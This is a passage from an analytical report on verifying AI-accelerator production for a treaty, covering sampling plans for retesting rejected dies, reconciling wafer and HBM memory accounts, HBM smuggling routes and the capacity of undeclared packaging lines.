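Inspectors should first count all the rejects. If the packager has simply removed 1,200 dies, the store will hold 18,000 instead of the 19,200 recorded in the books. A careful cheat would therefore replace the missing dies with others, or leave the good dies there until the inspectors had gone.

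Nuclear inspectors combine a full count with a random sample for the same reason. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017) gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, where a state would have to replace 15 with dummies to divert a significant quantity of uranium. Inspectors count all 100 and measure five chosen at random, which gives them about a 50 per cent chance of picking at least one dummy.

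The number of rejects to examine is approximately

$$n \approx \left(1 - \beta^{1/d}\right) \times \left(N - \frac{d-1}{2}\right)$$

where:

- $n$ is the number of rejects that inspectors must examine, rounded up
- $N$ is the number of rejects that the packager has declared
- $d$ is the number of those that are false or missing
- $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of missing all of them, so a 95 per cent chance of detection means $\beta = 0.05$.

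To see where this comes from, imagine that inspectors have chosen their $n$ rejects at random. The chance that one particular false reject is outside the sample is $1 - n/N$. If it is, the chance that a second one is also outside is $1 - n/(N-1)$, and so on for all $d$ of them. The denominators run from $N$ down to $N - d + 1$, and their average is $N - (d-1)/2$. Using this average every time gives

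$$\beta \approx \left(1 - \frac{n}{N - (d-1)/2}\right)^d$$

and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

With 19,200 declared rejects, inspectors need to examine only about 47 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,200 false ones. If only 16 are false, inspectors need to examine about 3,280. Assuming five minutes of machine time per die, the smaller sample takes about four hours and the larger one more than 11 days.

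The formula appears in different symbols in IAEA (1982), a statistical manual for nuclear inspectors. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, recommend it to election officials deciding how many precincts to recount, and prove that it never gives too small a sample. The IAEA manual also gives the simpler version behind the earlier table of detection goals, which uses $N$ in place of the second bracket. This version gives slightly larger samples than necessary, but Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that it never exceeds the exact answer by more than three items in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards.

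Aslam and colleagues also describe the Rule of Three, a shortcut for achieving a 95 per cent chance of detection by examining enough items to expect three bad ones. If 1,200 of the 19,200 rejects are false, or one in 16, inspectors should examine 48. If only 16 are false, the rule gives 3,600. This is more than necessary because the rule allows for picking the same die twice, which inspectors would not do.

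If inspectors examine 47 rejects and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1,200 of all the rejects are false, but several hundred still could be. They would have to examine every reject to show that none are false.

### Spreading the fraud around

A cheat might divide the false entries among several groups of dies, hoping that each group would hold too few to find. The IAEA manual shows that this doesn't work if inspectors plan the sample from each group as though the whole loss were there. The chance of missing the fraud in any one group rises, but the chance of missing it in every group is the product of these chances. In the manual's example, a uranium fuel plant has seven groups of items and inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 1,500 kg. Across the manual's three ways of dividing the loss, the chance of missing it in a single group is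 often well over half, but the chance of missing it in all seven stays between 4.3 and 4.9 per cent.

In the chip example, someone could also hide good dies among the 500 that the packager lost in dicing and the 1,209 packages that failed final test. To catch a total of 16 false entries, inspectors would examine about 17 per cent of each group. This adds about 85 dies from dicing and 206 packages to the 3,280 sort rejects.

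The same applies over time. To detect cheating that amounts to 16 false rejects over a year, inspectors must examine about 3,280 rejects a month, or more than 39,000 a year. About 48 a month is enough if the goal is to detect cheating that amounts to 1,200 false rejects a year.

Inspectors also have to choose individual dies at random, because the packager could concentrate false rejects on some of the wafers. Retesting every reject on three random wafers would be quicker and would cover about 58 dies, more than the 47 required. But if the packager had put 12 false rejects on each of 100 wafers and none on the rest, the three wafers would include at least one of those 100 only 27 per cent of the time. A random sample of 47 dies would come from about 46 different wafers, which seems manageable. A sample of 3,280 would come from about 970 of the 1,000, so the packager would have to hold back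 nearly its whole month's production for inspection.

### What if the retest is wrong?

The formula holds only if examination always detects a false or missing reject. A count will usually reveal an empty position, but retesting is less reliable. A working die may fail the retest because the test needles make poor contact, or because the inspectors' machine runs hotter or faster than the original. The packager might also supply a test program designed to fail good dies.

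*More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US Department of Agriculture's animal health service (APHIS), gives a version of the formula for animal disease that allows for this kind of error by including the probability that a test recognises an infected animal. The table below applies that version to the 19,200 rejects, again for a 95 per cent chance of detection.

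| False or missing rejects | Retest recognises all of them | Retest recognises 80% | Retest recognises 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 47 | 59 | 95 |
| 100 | 566 | 707 | 1,132 |
| 16 | 3,278 | 4,097 | 6,556 |

If the retest recognised fewer than about 17 per cent of false rejects, inspectors could examine all 19,200 rejects and still have less than a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 16 false ones.

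Swaps are a more serious problem. If the packager replaces a good die with a dead one from an older batch, the retest will find a dead die, which matches the record. A larger sample doesn't help, because retesting can't detect any of these swaps. The inspectors therefore have to retest the rejects while they are still part of the wafer. The inspectorate would choose the positions after the packager had filed the wafer map but before dicing, and the packager would keep the chosen wafers whole until the inspectors had finished. Inspectors would then watch the rejects being destroyed, so that the packager couldn't remove good dies that the sample had missed.

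Retests can also be wrong in the other direction, because some genuine rejects will pass. The APHIS formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that no healthy animal tests positive. Suppose that 1 per cent of genuine rejects pass a retest. An honest packager would then have a 38 per cent chance of at least one pass in a sample of 47. A sample of 500 would separate the cases much better, with about 5 passes expected from an honest packager and about 36 from one that had hidden 1,200 good dies.

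Finding 16 false rejects this way looks nearly hopeless. If the packager were honest, a sample of 3,280 would contain about 33 passes, and the fraud would add only about three. Aslam and colleagues note a similar difficulty with elections. Recounts in New Hampshire typically differed from the machine count by 0.5 to 1 per cent, so a fraud of that size might look normal.

Inspectors could narrow the gap by checking each die that passes a retest against the original test log. If a die narrowly missed a speed limit the first time and just meets it now, there is probably an innocent explanation. It is much harder to explain a die that works perfectly after the packager recorded it as completely dead.

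### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

Most mismatches will probably have nothing to do with diversion. Suppose the fab lists a 25-wafer lot, then holds back three wafers for extra processing and sends them two days later under a new lot number. The packager will first record 22 wafers, a shortage of 180 die positions, and then receive three it wasn't expecting. A full carrier that leaves the fab on the last day of one month and arrives on the second day of the next will make the two sites' monthly counts differ by 1,500 die positions.

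| Cause | What the books show | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Split lot | A small shortage, then extra wafers under a new lot number | The fab's lot history |
| Carrier in transit when the books close | A shipment with no receipt until the next month | Dispatch and arrival dates |
| Broken wafer missing from the loss record | Receipts agree, but the stock is 60 positions short | The broken pieces |
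| Misread wafer number | One unmatched shipment and one unmatched receipt, with equal totals | Reading the wafer again |
| Unfinished work left out | A shortage one month and a surplus the next | A count of everything on the line |

If a camera reads an 8 in a wafer's number as a B, both companies will still report 1,000 wafers, but one number on each list will have no match on the other. Misreads need some care because replacing a declared wafer with an undeclared one would produce the same mismatch.

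A cheat could also pass off thefts as ordinary errors, but inspectors might catch him by keeping a running sum of the differences. Honest clerical mistakes should sometimes raise the count and sometimes lower it. If each direction were equally likely, ten honest mistakes in a row would all lower the count only about once in 1,000 times. This test doesn't work for breakages, which always lower the count.

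The IAEA leaves very small unmatched transfers out of its reports to states. The cut-off is about 0.002 of the amount that might be enough for a bomb, or 16 grams of plutonium. A chip inspectorate couldn't safely make a similar exemption for wafers, since one wafer in the example has 42 good dies.

### Resolving a mismatch

The IAEA calls an inconsistency in the records a discrepancy, and treats it as a sign of missing material only if nobody can find a satisfactory explanation. Inspectors should first tell the packager to set aside any unmatched wafer before dicing, because sawing it would destroy the best evidence of what the wafer was. They should then start with the checks that are cheapest and disturb production least.

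To explain the extra wafer, an inspector would compare the packager's receipts with the fab's dispatch notes and lot histories, looking for split lots and shipments that left in one month and arrived in the next. She would also compare the accounts with the machine logs, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's accounts with its operating records. If someone has made a mistake, the correction should be a new entry that points to the old one, as IAEA rules require, so that the original figure stays visible.

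If the records don't explain the difference, the two companies jointly count the wafers again. The packager may have scanned one wafer twice, in which case there are only 1,000. For wafers already cut up, they count the dies, rejects and packages that came from them.

If there really are 1,001 wafers, inspectors next reread all the wafer numbers and look for a duplicate or one that the fab never listed. If the packager has already diced a wafer, they can read the fuse codes in the dies that still work. Rereading should also catch two errors that a recount would miss because they cancel out, such as one missing wafer and one extra wafer.

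**Inspect.** If the wafer is still unexplained, inspectors visit both sites. They examine the wafer's circuit design, interview the people who handled it and ask the fab to account for it. If the problem is a false reject, they should draw a second, larger sample, as the IAEA does when its first sample contains a defect. Aslam and colleagues recommend the same approach for elections, where one bad precinct is a reason to investigate more widely but doesn't prove the result was wrong.

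All this has to happen quickly. The IAEA usually has 60 days after an inspection to report any discrepancies to the state. In that time, a packager could turn an unlisted wafer into finished accelerators and ship them. It would be more sensible to allow a few days for the records and the recount, and perhaps two weeks for the whole process.

If the extra wafer stays unexplained, inspectors should assume there may be others. A missing wafer means a loss of at most 60 dies in this example, but inspectors can't tell from the packager's records how many undeclared wafers went elsewhere.

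## Checking the counts against memory, interposer and substrate supplies

A fab and a packager can both leave the same wafer out of their books, but its dies can't become AI accelerators without other parts. Each package normally takes a fixed number of HBM stacks, an interposer and a substrate, and other companies often supply these parts. Inspectors who know how many of these parts a packager received can therefore estimate how many packages it built without relying on its wafer records.

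High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most useful part to count. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market, so inspectors would have few suppliers to ask. HBM is also expensive, which gives companies a reason to keep good records. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has estimated that it makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

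### What goes into a package

The table covers one Nvidia product and three from Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend accelerators. It uses 2026 figures from the research group Epoch AI. The 910C's count of eight stacks comes from dividing its 128 GB of memory by the 16 GB capacity of the stacks that Huawei had stockpiled.

| Package | Processor dies | HBM stacks | Packages from 1 million stacks |
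|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2 | 8 | 125,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | 8 | 125,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2 | 4 | 250,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2 | Probably none | No limit from HBM |

A Blackwell package also takes one substrate and, on the figures in Nvidia's film, a sixteenth of an interposer wafer.

Inspectors should count memory stacks rather than gigabytes. The 950DT comes with either 96 GB or 144 GB, and Epoch AI thinks both versions have four stacks, with more layers in the larger one. Dividing a delivery's gigabytes by the wrong capacity could put the package count off by as much as 50%.

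### Memory for 1,200 missing dies

In the fictional month described earlier, a packager recorded 1,200 good dies as rejects, and its books still matched the fab's. It declared 40,300 packages. Suppose that each package takes six HBM stacks and that the packager secretly built packages from the 1,200 dies itself. Its memory account might look like this:

| Entry | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| In stock at the start | 20,000 |
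| Delivered, according to the memory makers | 252,000 |
| In stock at the end | 20,200 |
| **Used during the month** | **251,800** |
| Needed for 40,300 declared packages | 241,800 |
| Damaged stacks that inspectors counted | 2,800 |
| **Unexplained** | **7,200** |

Dividing 7,200 by six gives 1,200 packages. In general, if $h$ is the number of stacks in each package, the number of packages that the memory implies is

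$$N = \frac{S_{\text{open}} + R - S_{\text{close}} - L}{h}$$

where $S$ and $R$ stand for stocks and deliveries, as in the earlier account balance, and $L$ is the number of stacks lost. The deliveries have to come from the memory makers' own records, because the packager could simply leave 7,200 stacks out of its receipts.

The packager could close the gap in two other ways. It could report the 7,200 stacks as damaged, which would raise its damage rate from about 1 per cent to 4 per cent, so inspectors need to see the damaged stacks. It could also reuse memory from failed packages. The 1,209 packages that failed final test contain 7,254 stacks, just enough for the secret packages. Inspectors should therefore witness the destruction of failed packages with their memory still attached.

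The packager could instead sell the 1,200 dies to somebody who already has memory. Its own memory account would then balance, and inspectors could find the gap only in the accounts of whoever supplied the buyer. The same is true of the wafer that the fab secretly sent to an undeclared plant. The roughly 40 packages made from that wafer would need about 240 memory stacks, so a memory maker must have left them out of its books or a declared buyer must have passed them on. The inspectorate therefore needs an account for every stack that memory makers ship, including those that go to companies outside the AI business.

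US export rules already require a count like this in some cases. *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lets companies export some slower kinds of HBM without a licence if they send it directly to the packaging site. A packager with its headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the chip's designer. Any other packager has to return the finished packages to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many HBM units as it sent. If the numbers differ by more than 1 per cent, the exporter must stop supplying that packager and designer until it has explained the difference. If it can't, it has to report the case to BIS within 60 days.

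A one per cent tolerance is too loose for the strictest treaty goal. In the example, it would allow 2,520 memory stacks to go missing in a month. That is enough for 420 packages, or 26 times the limit that Scher and colleagues would set for an unmonitored cluster. But an inspectorate could investigate any difference, however small, as it could with dies.

### Interposers, substrates and test time

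At 16 Blackwell packages per interposer wafer, 1,200 undeclared packages would use up 75 interposer wafers. Counting interposer wafers is a good check when the packager buys them from another company. But TSMC makes interposers for its own packaging lines, so in that case the count is just another TSMC record.

Packagers buy substrates from outside suppliers more often than they buy interposers. Specialist firms such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan make the substrates. Each package uses one, and a substrate designed for one product rarely fits another. Counting substrates also covers accelerators without HBM. But substrates cost much less than memory, so a packager could order a few thousand spares without attracting much attention.

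Test-machine hours are weaker evidence. If final test takes ten minutes per package, the 40,300 declared packages need about 6,700 hours and the 1,200 secret ones add another 200 hours. But packagers routinely retest failures, and a rise in retests from 5 to 8 per cent of packages would also add about 200 hours. A cheat could also shorten the test. The machine logs are more useful for finding odd events, such as a tester that ran all night with no lot recorded.

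### How much the memory count can prove

Analysts have already used HBM to estimate Huawei's output without access to its accounts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that China bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910C packages at eight stacks each. The package figure doesn't account for stacks that broke or went to other companies.

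Epoch AI estimates how many memory stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 10.4 million stacks, 80 per cent of the 13 million total. By then Huawei had built about 300,000 of an older chip, the 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs with eight each. Those packages hold 6.08 million stacks. If only 80 per cent of the stacks that enter assembly end up in working packages, Huawei used 7.6 million to make them. After similar losses, the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

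Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference to the estimate. The same calculation gives 410,000 packages if 90 per cent of the stacks survived assembly, and 150,000 if Huawei got only 70 per cent of the stockpile. An inspector who could enter Huawei's stores and watch its assembly line wouldn't need to guess the survival rate or Huawei's share of the stockpile.

Deliveries in any one month can also be misleading. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. That is enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than all the Ascend chips they expected Huawei to make in 2025. A government that left such a stockpile out of its first declaration under a treaty could supply a secret packaging line for years without new deliveries. Inspectors would have to count existing memory on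 the first day and search for undeclared stocks.

The number of chips that a given supply of HBM can support also depends on their design. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs or up to 500,000 950DTs. Huawei has also avoided the HBM limit for some products. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, half of them 950PRs. These probably use slower memory related to the kind in phones, so an inspector who counted only HBM would miss them.

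The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units in 2026. This forecast is consistent with Epoch AI's total, but the match only weakly supports the HBM method because half of that total doesn't depend on HBM.

Other products also use HBM. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia takes 52 per cent of the world's supply in 2026, which leaves almost half for other designers. Inspectors would need a parts list for each product, and should open a few packages of each to check the list. If a designer claimed eight stacks per package but used six, every three declared packages would free enough memory for one secret package.

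A surplus of memory is a reason to look for undeclared packages, but it doesn't prove that they exist. A shortage is harder to explain innocently, because a packager that declares more packages than its known memory could supply must have got some memory from a source that the inspectorate doesn't know about.

### Memory that left the package again

Memory doesn't always stay in the package. In 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that HBM was reaching China despite the US ban, because the ban covered HBM on its own but not HBM inside chips below a performance limit. According to the firm, Samsung's distributor CoAsia supplied HBM to the design company Faraday, which had the packager SPIL mount it beside a cheap processor. Faraday then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could recover the memory to use in other chips. SemiAnalysis considered the shipments technically legal.

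Patel and colleagues believed that this route had closed by September 2025, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. Similar shipments have since appeared elsewhere. In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that the technique had begun to spread among smugglers. According to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, the processors are deliberately useless and the packages pass as low-end chips.

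The amount of memory involved is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that it would be enough for 80,000 950DTs in 2026, based on unusual rises in the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, but it calls the estimate highly speculative.

Such a scheme is a problem for a treaty because every record in it could be true. The memory maker would have sold the stacks, the packager would have mounted them, and the finished packages would have left with the right number inside. An inspector who marked those stacks as used would lose track of them just before they became available for an AI chip. A performance limit wouldn't help, because a decoy processor would easily stay under it.

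The simplest answer is to track every package that contains HBM, however weak its processor, until it reaches a known user or is destroyed in front of an inspector. Inspectors could also ask whether the processor has any use for so much fast memory. If memory makers reported the serial number of each stack, an inspector who later opened or powered up an accelerator could check whether its memory had been recorded as going into a different product. Serial numbers wouldn't help with accelerators in a data centre that inspectors never found.

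Stan (2026) writes in *HBM smuggling* that Huawei has reportedly told some clients to find their own HBM. If customers bring memory to the packager, it won't appear in the chip designer's purchase records, so the packager would have to record stacks it didn't buy.

### Who keeps the books

A second record is valuable only if its keeper is unlikely to join in a lie. The chance that both records are false is

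$$P(\text{both false}) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $A$ means that the fab falsifies its record and $B$ that the packager falsifies its own to match. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the fab cheats. If an independent packager would go along with it one time in ten, the chance of two matching false records is 1 per cent. If the same managers run both sites and the packager would go along nine times in ten, it is 9 per cent, hardly better than having one record.

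| Chain | Who records wafers and packages | Who records the memory | Who could arrange for all the records to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC wafers, Amkor packaging | Two companies | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | Several companies in different countries, acting together |
| TSMC wafers and packaging | TSMC | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | TSMC and the memory maker |
| Intel wafers and packaging | Intel | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | Intel and the memory maker |
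| Samsung wafers, packaging and memory | Samsung | Samsung | Samsung |
| SMIC wafers, Huawei's packagers, CXMT memory | Companies under Chinese authority | CXMT | The Chinese government |

Counts from TSMC and Amkor, an American packaging and test company, are a fairly strong check on each other because the two companies have different owners and home governments. Counts from TSMC and SPIL are a weaker check because both companies are Taiwanese and the same government could pressure them. In either case, the packager may depend on a large chip designer for income and might make a false entry to keep that designer's business. A dishonest designer may not need this help, since Huawei obtained TSMC-made dies through another customer's orders without anyone having to miscount them.

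When TSMC packages its own wafers, even separate accounts for each building can't expose a diversion that the company's leadership ordered. The best outside records are then those of the HBM suppliers, because TSMC doesn't sell HBM. The same applies to Intel, but Samsung makes logic wafers, packages them and produces HBM. If Samsung used its own memory in a customer's accelerator, the main outside records would be those of the substrate supplier and the customer.

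A supply chain under one government is even harder to check. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes a state-backed network of Huawei companies that aims to cover every step from logic and memory to advanced packaging. It also describes two fabs owned by SMIC, China's leading foundry, with an overhead track that moves wafers between them automatically. US regulators treat the two fabs as separate sites. Treaty inspectors would need to either count the wafers on the track or keep a single account for both buildings.

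Companies in such a chain may be legally separate, but that adds little assurance if the state wants them to cooperate. CSIS cites industry sources who say that Chinese chip firms have used shell companies and partners to deceive American exporters. China could raise a similar objection to a wholly American chain, with Intel making the wafers, Micron the memory and Amkor the packages.

A foreign memory or substrate maker adds an independent record if it is outside the suspected government's reach and reports directly to the inspectorate. It should also sell directly to the packager or designer. If it sells through a distributor, as Samsung reportedly did in Greater China, its records show only that the distributor received the memory. The BIS exception doesn't allow sales to distributors, and a treaty could copy that rule. A Japanese substrate maker could provide a similar check on a Taiwanese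 or Chinese packager, but a Taiwanese substrate maker would provide a weaker check on TSMC.

### As China makes its own HBM

Before the US controls, Huawei bought most of its HBM from Samsung. An inspector with sales records from Samsung and the distributor could have estimated the maximum number of HBM accelerators Huawei could build, without trusting any Chinese company. The controls stopped most of those sales. They limit Huawei's production, but they also mean that foreign suppliers' records no longer reliably track it, because smuggled memory goes unreported.

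Huawei still depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 750,000 Ascend chips with HBM. About 430,000 use memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier and 80,000 use memory smuggled during the year, so roughly two thirds contain foreign HBM. The other 240,000 use HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year.

CXMT has started to make HBM, so Koopmanschap and Barten's list of the only producers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) is out of date. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in many recent accelerators. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people who said that CXMT would begin production even though as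 little as 20 per cent of the chips were usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, puts the usable share at 20 to 30 per cent, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and says that CXMT planned to start within two months.

The supply of Chinese-made HBM should grow quickly from this low base. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It estimates that Chinese-made HBM could then support Ascend chips equal to about one million H100s a year. Scher and colleagues warn that bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, of which HBM is a clear example, are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement is delayed.

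CXMT's records could still help inspectors, but inspectors would need to check them as carefully as the fab's. Low yields make that checking harder. Suppose CXMT declared one million good stacks at a yield of 20 per cent when the true yield was 30 per cent. It would have 500,000 undeclared stacks, enough for 125,000 950DTs, even though its wafer count was correct. Inspectors would therefore have to retest rejected memory, just as they retest rejected processor dies.

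They would also need to follow the memory to other sites. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack their own HBM, but Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Chinese OSATs JCET and Tongfu were building capacity to do this for CXMT. Each would need its own memory account, including wafers received from CXMT but not yet stacked.

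## Packaging and test houses outside the declared chain

Someone who had secretly obtained wafers and memory would still need a plant to package them together. If that plant were undeclared, the records of every declared site would still balance, so inspectors would need other evidence to judge how likely such a plant was to exist and to find it.

### Three levels of difficulty

The easiest job is testing dies and putting them in ordinary packages. Many firms can do this, and new capacity is cheap. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) describes an expansion by Mingtai, a packager in Chengdu, that costs RMB 500 million (about 74 million dollars) and should add capacity for more than ten billion devices a year. Most of these will presumably be small, simple chips. But the expansion includes flip-chip lines, which mount dies face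 down on a substrate, a technique that also works for large processors.

A plant that can do only simple packaging couldn't finish stolen H100 or Blackwell dies, because their memory connections are designed for HBM and need much finer wiring than an ordinary substrate has. To use such a plant, a cheat would have to get a fab to make a different chip design.

Mounting logic beside HBM is harder because a machine has to line up thousands of tiny contacts on every die and memory stack, and one bad part can ruin the whole module. Few firms do this in large volumes, but the skill is spreading. TrendForce reports that OSATs have started taking on the chip-on-wafer step, the more demanding part of CoWoS.

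The hardest task for an undeclared packaging line is to package the newest designs with few losses. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC now loses less than 2 per cent. A secret line would probably do much worse. At a yield of 98 per cent, producing 10,000 working Blackwell packages would require parts for about 10,200, including 81,600 HBM stacks. At 50 per cent, it would require parts for 20,000, including 160,000 stacks. A poor yield therefore makes the diversion of parts larger and easier to notice, but doesn't prevent it. Chinese firms have already accepted heavy losses in fabrication. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 per cent.

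### Who has the capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so the available figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI uses 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month for the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gives a target of 125,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), based on a Taiwanese news report, gives 130,000 by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028.

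TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports that TSMC's OSAT partners could add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, bringing the total to nearly 200,000. TSMC would then have about 70 per cent of that. Its share of world capacity is probably somewhat lower, because the total seems to leave out Samsung, Intel and the Chinese firms.

The table also draws on NIST's *Amkor Technology, Inc. (Arizona)*, a US government page about a subsidised plant. SJ Semiconductor's planned output comes from *半导体材料跟踪点评*, a Chinese broker's note by Chen and Chen (2025). Li (2026) reports the company's new plant in *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project*. The Tongfu entry comes from TrendForce (2026).

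| Firm | Home | Capacity or plans |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | About 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 |
| ASE and its subsidiary SPIL | Taiwan | 20,000 to 25,000 a month, in an earlier forecast |
| Amkor | United States | Arizona plant for 14,500 a month, with production from about the start of 2028 |
| Samsung | South Korea | Its own packaging technology, alongside its HBM |
| Intel | United States | EMIB, a rival to CoWoS |
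| SJ Semiconductor | China | Project for 16,000 a month at full output; another plant under construction in Shanghai |
| JCET | China | Shanghai plant costing RMB 7.8 billion, with production from late 2028 |
| Tongfu | China | Raising RMB 4.4 billion to expand several kinds of packaging |

These figures go out of date quickly. In June 2025 DIGITIMES forecast global capacity for 1.3 million CoWoS and similar wafers in 2026. Investors cited by TrendForce have since projected about the same number for TSMC alone. An inspectorate would need to update its list of plants several times a year.

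### What 10,000 packages a month would take

Amkor's Arizona plant is a useful comparison because its plans are public. NIST expects it to cost 1.7 billion dollars and create 2,000 manufacturing jobs, while a fact sheet from Amkor (2026) gives 2 billion dollars, 1,300 staff and about a million square feet (93,000 square metres) of space.

Based on the figures in Nvidia's film, 10,000 Blackwell packages would need 625 interposer wafers, or 4.3 per cent of the Arizona plant's planned monthly output. The same share of the plant's cost, staff and space comes to 73 to 86 million dollars, 56 to 86 people and about 4,000 square metres. TSMC's packaging plant at Zhunan in Taiwan is more compact. TSMC says the site covers 14.3 hectares and can process more than a million wafers a year, so 625 a month would correspond to about 1,100 square metres of land.

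| What the line needs | Amount | How the estimate works |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers a month | 440 | Two good dies per package and 45 per wafer |
| HBM stacks a month | 80,000 | Eight per package |
| Machines that place dies and memory | 1 or 2 | 100,000 placements a month, at an assumed 200 an hour |
| Test machines | 7 | Five minutes per die and ten per package, with each machine running 600 hours a month |
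| Space | 1,000 to 4,000 square metres | Scaled from Zhunan and Arizona |
| Power | 1 to 4 megawatts | An assumed 1 kilowatt per square metre |
| Staff | 60 to 90 | Scaled from Arizona |
| Building and equipment | 73 to 86 million dollars | Scaled from Arizona |

The estimates assume that nothing breaks. A small plant would also be less efficient than a large one, because it would need at least one machine for every step, including thinning, sawing, moulding and inspection, and enough people to cover each shift. A staff of 100 to 200 seems more realistic. The table also assumes that someone else makes the interposers. Their wiring is coarse compared with a processor's, so an older fab could supply them.

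Even with these allowances, the line could fit in a building the size of a large supermarket. Its monthly use of interposer wafers would equal about 0.3 per cent of the industry total of nearly 200,000.

A cheat might not need such a large line. If eight of Nvidia's B200s equal 18 H100s, as in Parshall's figures, a cluster equal to 5,000 H100s needs about 2,200 B200 packages. A line processing fewer than three interposer wafers a week could make them in a year. Eight packages, which need only half an interposer wafer, would exceed Scher and colleagues' limit for an unmonitored cluster. A research laboratory with the right machines could make that many, so searching for secret packaging lines can't enforce the strictest limit.

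### Does concentration make tracking feasible?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors can monitor every new AI chip because so few companies make the essential parts. They point out that TSMC dominates advanced packaging, with "no current alternative at comparable scale or yield", and that there are only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and HBM makers. They also argue that a fab for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret.

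In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) likewise considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, and warns that tracking would become substantially harder if the supply chain spread out. But Barnett's examples of concentration are fabs, HBM and the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on wafers, not packaging.

The capacity figures support Koopmanschap and Barten on declared production. The eight groups in the table do most of this work, and an inspectorate could keep staff at all their relevant plants. Much of the expansion elsewhere will also take years. TrendForce counted nearly ten Chinese projects, together worth almost RMB 40 billion, announced between May and July 2026, but some are for car chips or memory. JCET's new plant won't start production until late 2028, and Forehope, another Chinese packager, plans to build its RMB 10.3 billion site over eight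 years.

The same figures are weak evidence about a secret line, because TSMC's 70 per cent share doesn't make it any harder to package 625 wafers a month elsewhere. Packaging capacity is also easier to build than fabrication capacity. TrendForce notes that CoWoS doesn't need the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that are used to make the most advanced chips and cost more than 150 million dollars each. Asia Times describes China as "relatively immune" to US technology controls in packaging and testing, because it already has a large industry and sophisticated technology.

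AI chip packaging could more plausibly be hidden on older lines than in a secret building. The American Enterprise Institute documents how Chinese fabs use older lithography machines to make near-frontier chips. Packagers could adapt their lines more easily than fabs because the equipment for AI chips overlaps with what they already use. According to TechPowerUp, the Taiwanese toolmaker GPTC, one of the main suppliers of cleaning and etching equipment for CoWoS, also supplies ASE, Amkor and Chinese packagers. A plant that openly packages phone chips could install a few extra machines and package AI chips on one floor. SJ Semiconductor could make 10,000 Blackwell-sized packages with about 4 per cent of the capacity planned for its 16,000-wafer project. An agreement should therefore cover every site with suitable equipment, not only those declared as packaging AI chips.

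Some designs avoid advanced packaging altogether. Nvidia's gaming cards put a single die in an ordinary package, with slower memory chips on the circuit board around it. About half of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 will probably not use HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics chips from their analysis, so their conclusion doesn't cover this route. Other new designs are less of a problem. For example, CoWoP, which Nvidia is reportedly developing, would remove the substrate by mounting the interposer assembly directly on a circuit board, but it would still require the difficult step of joining logic and memory.

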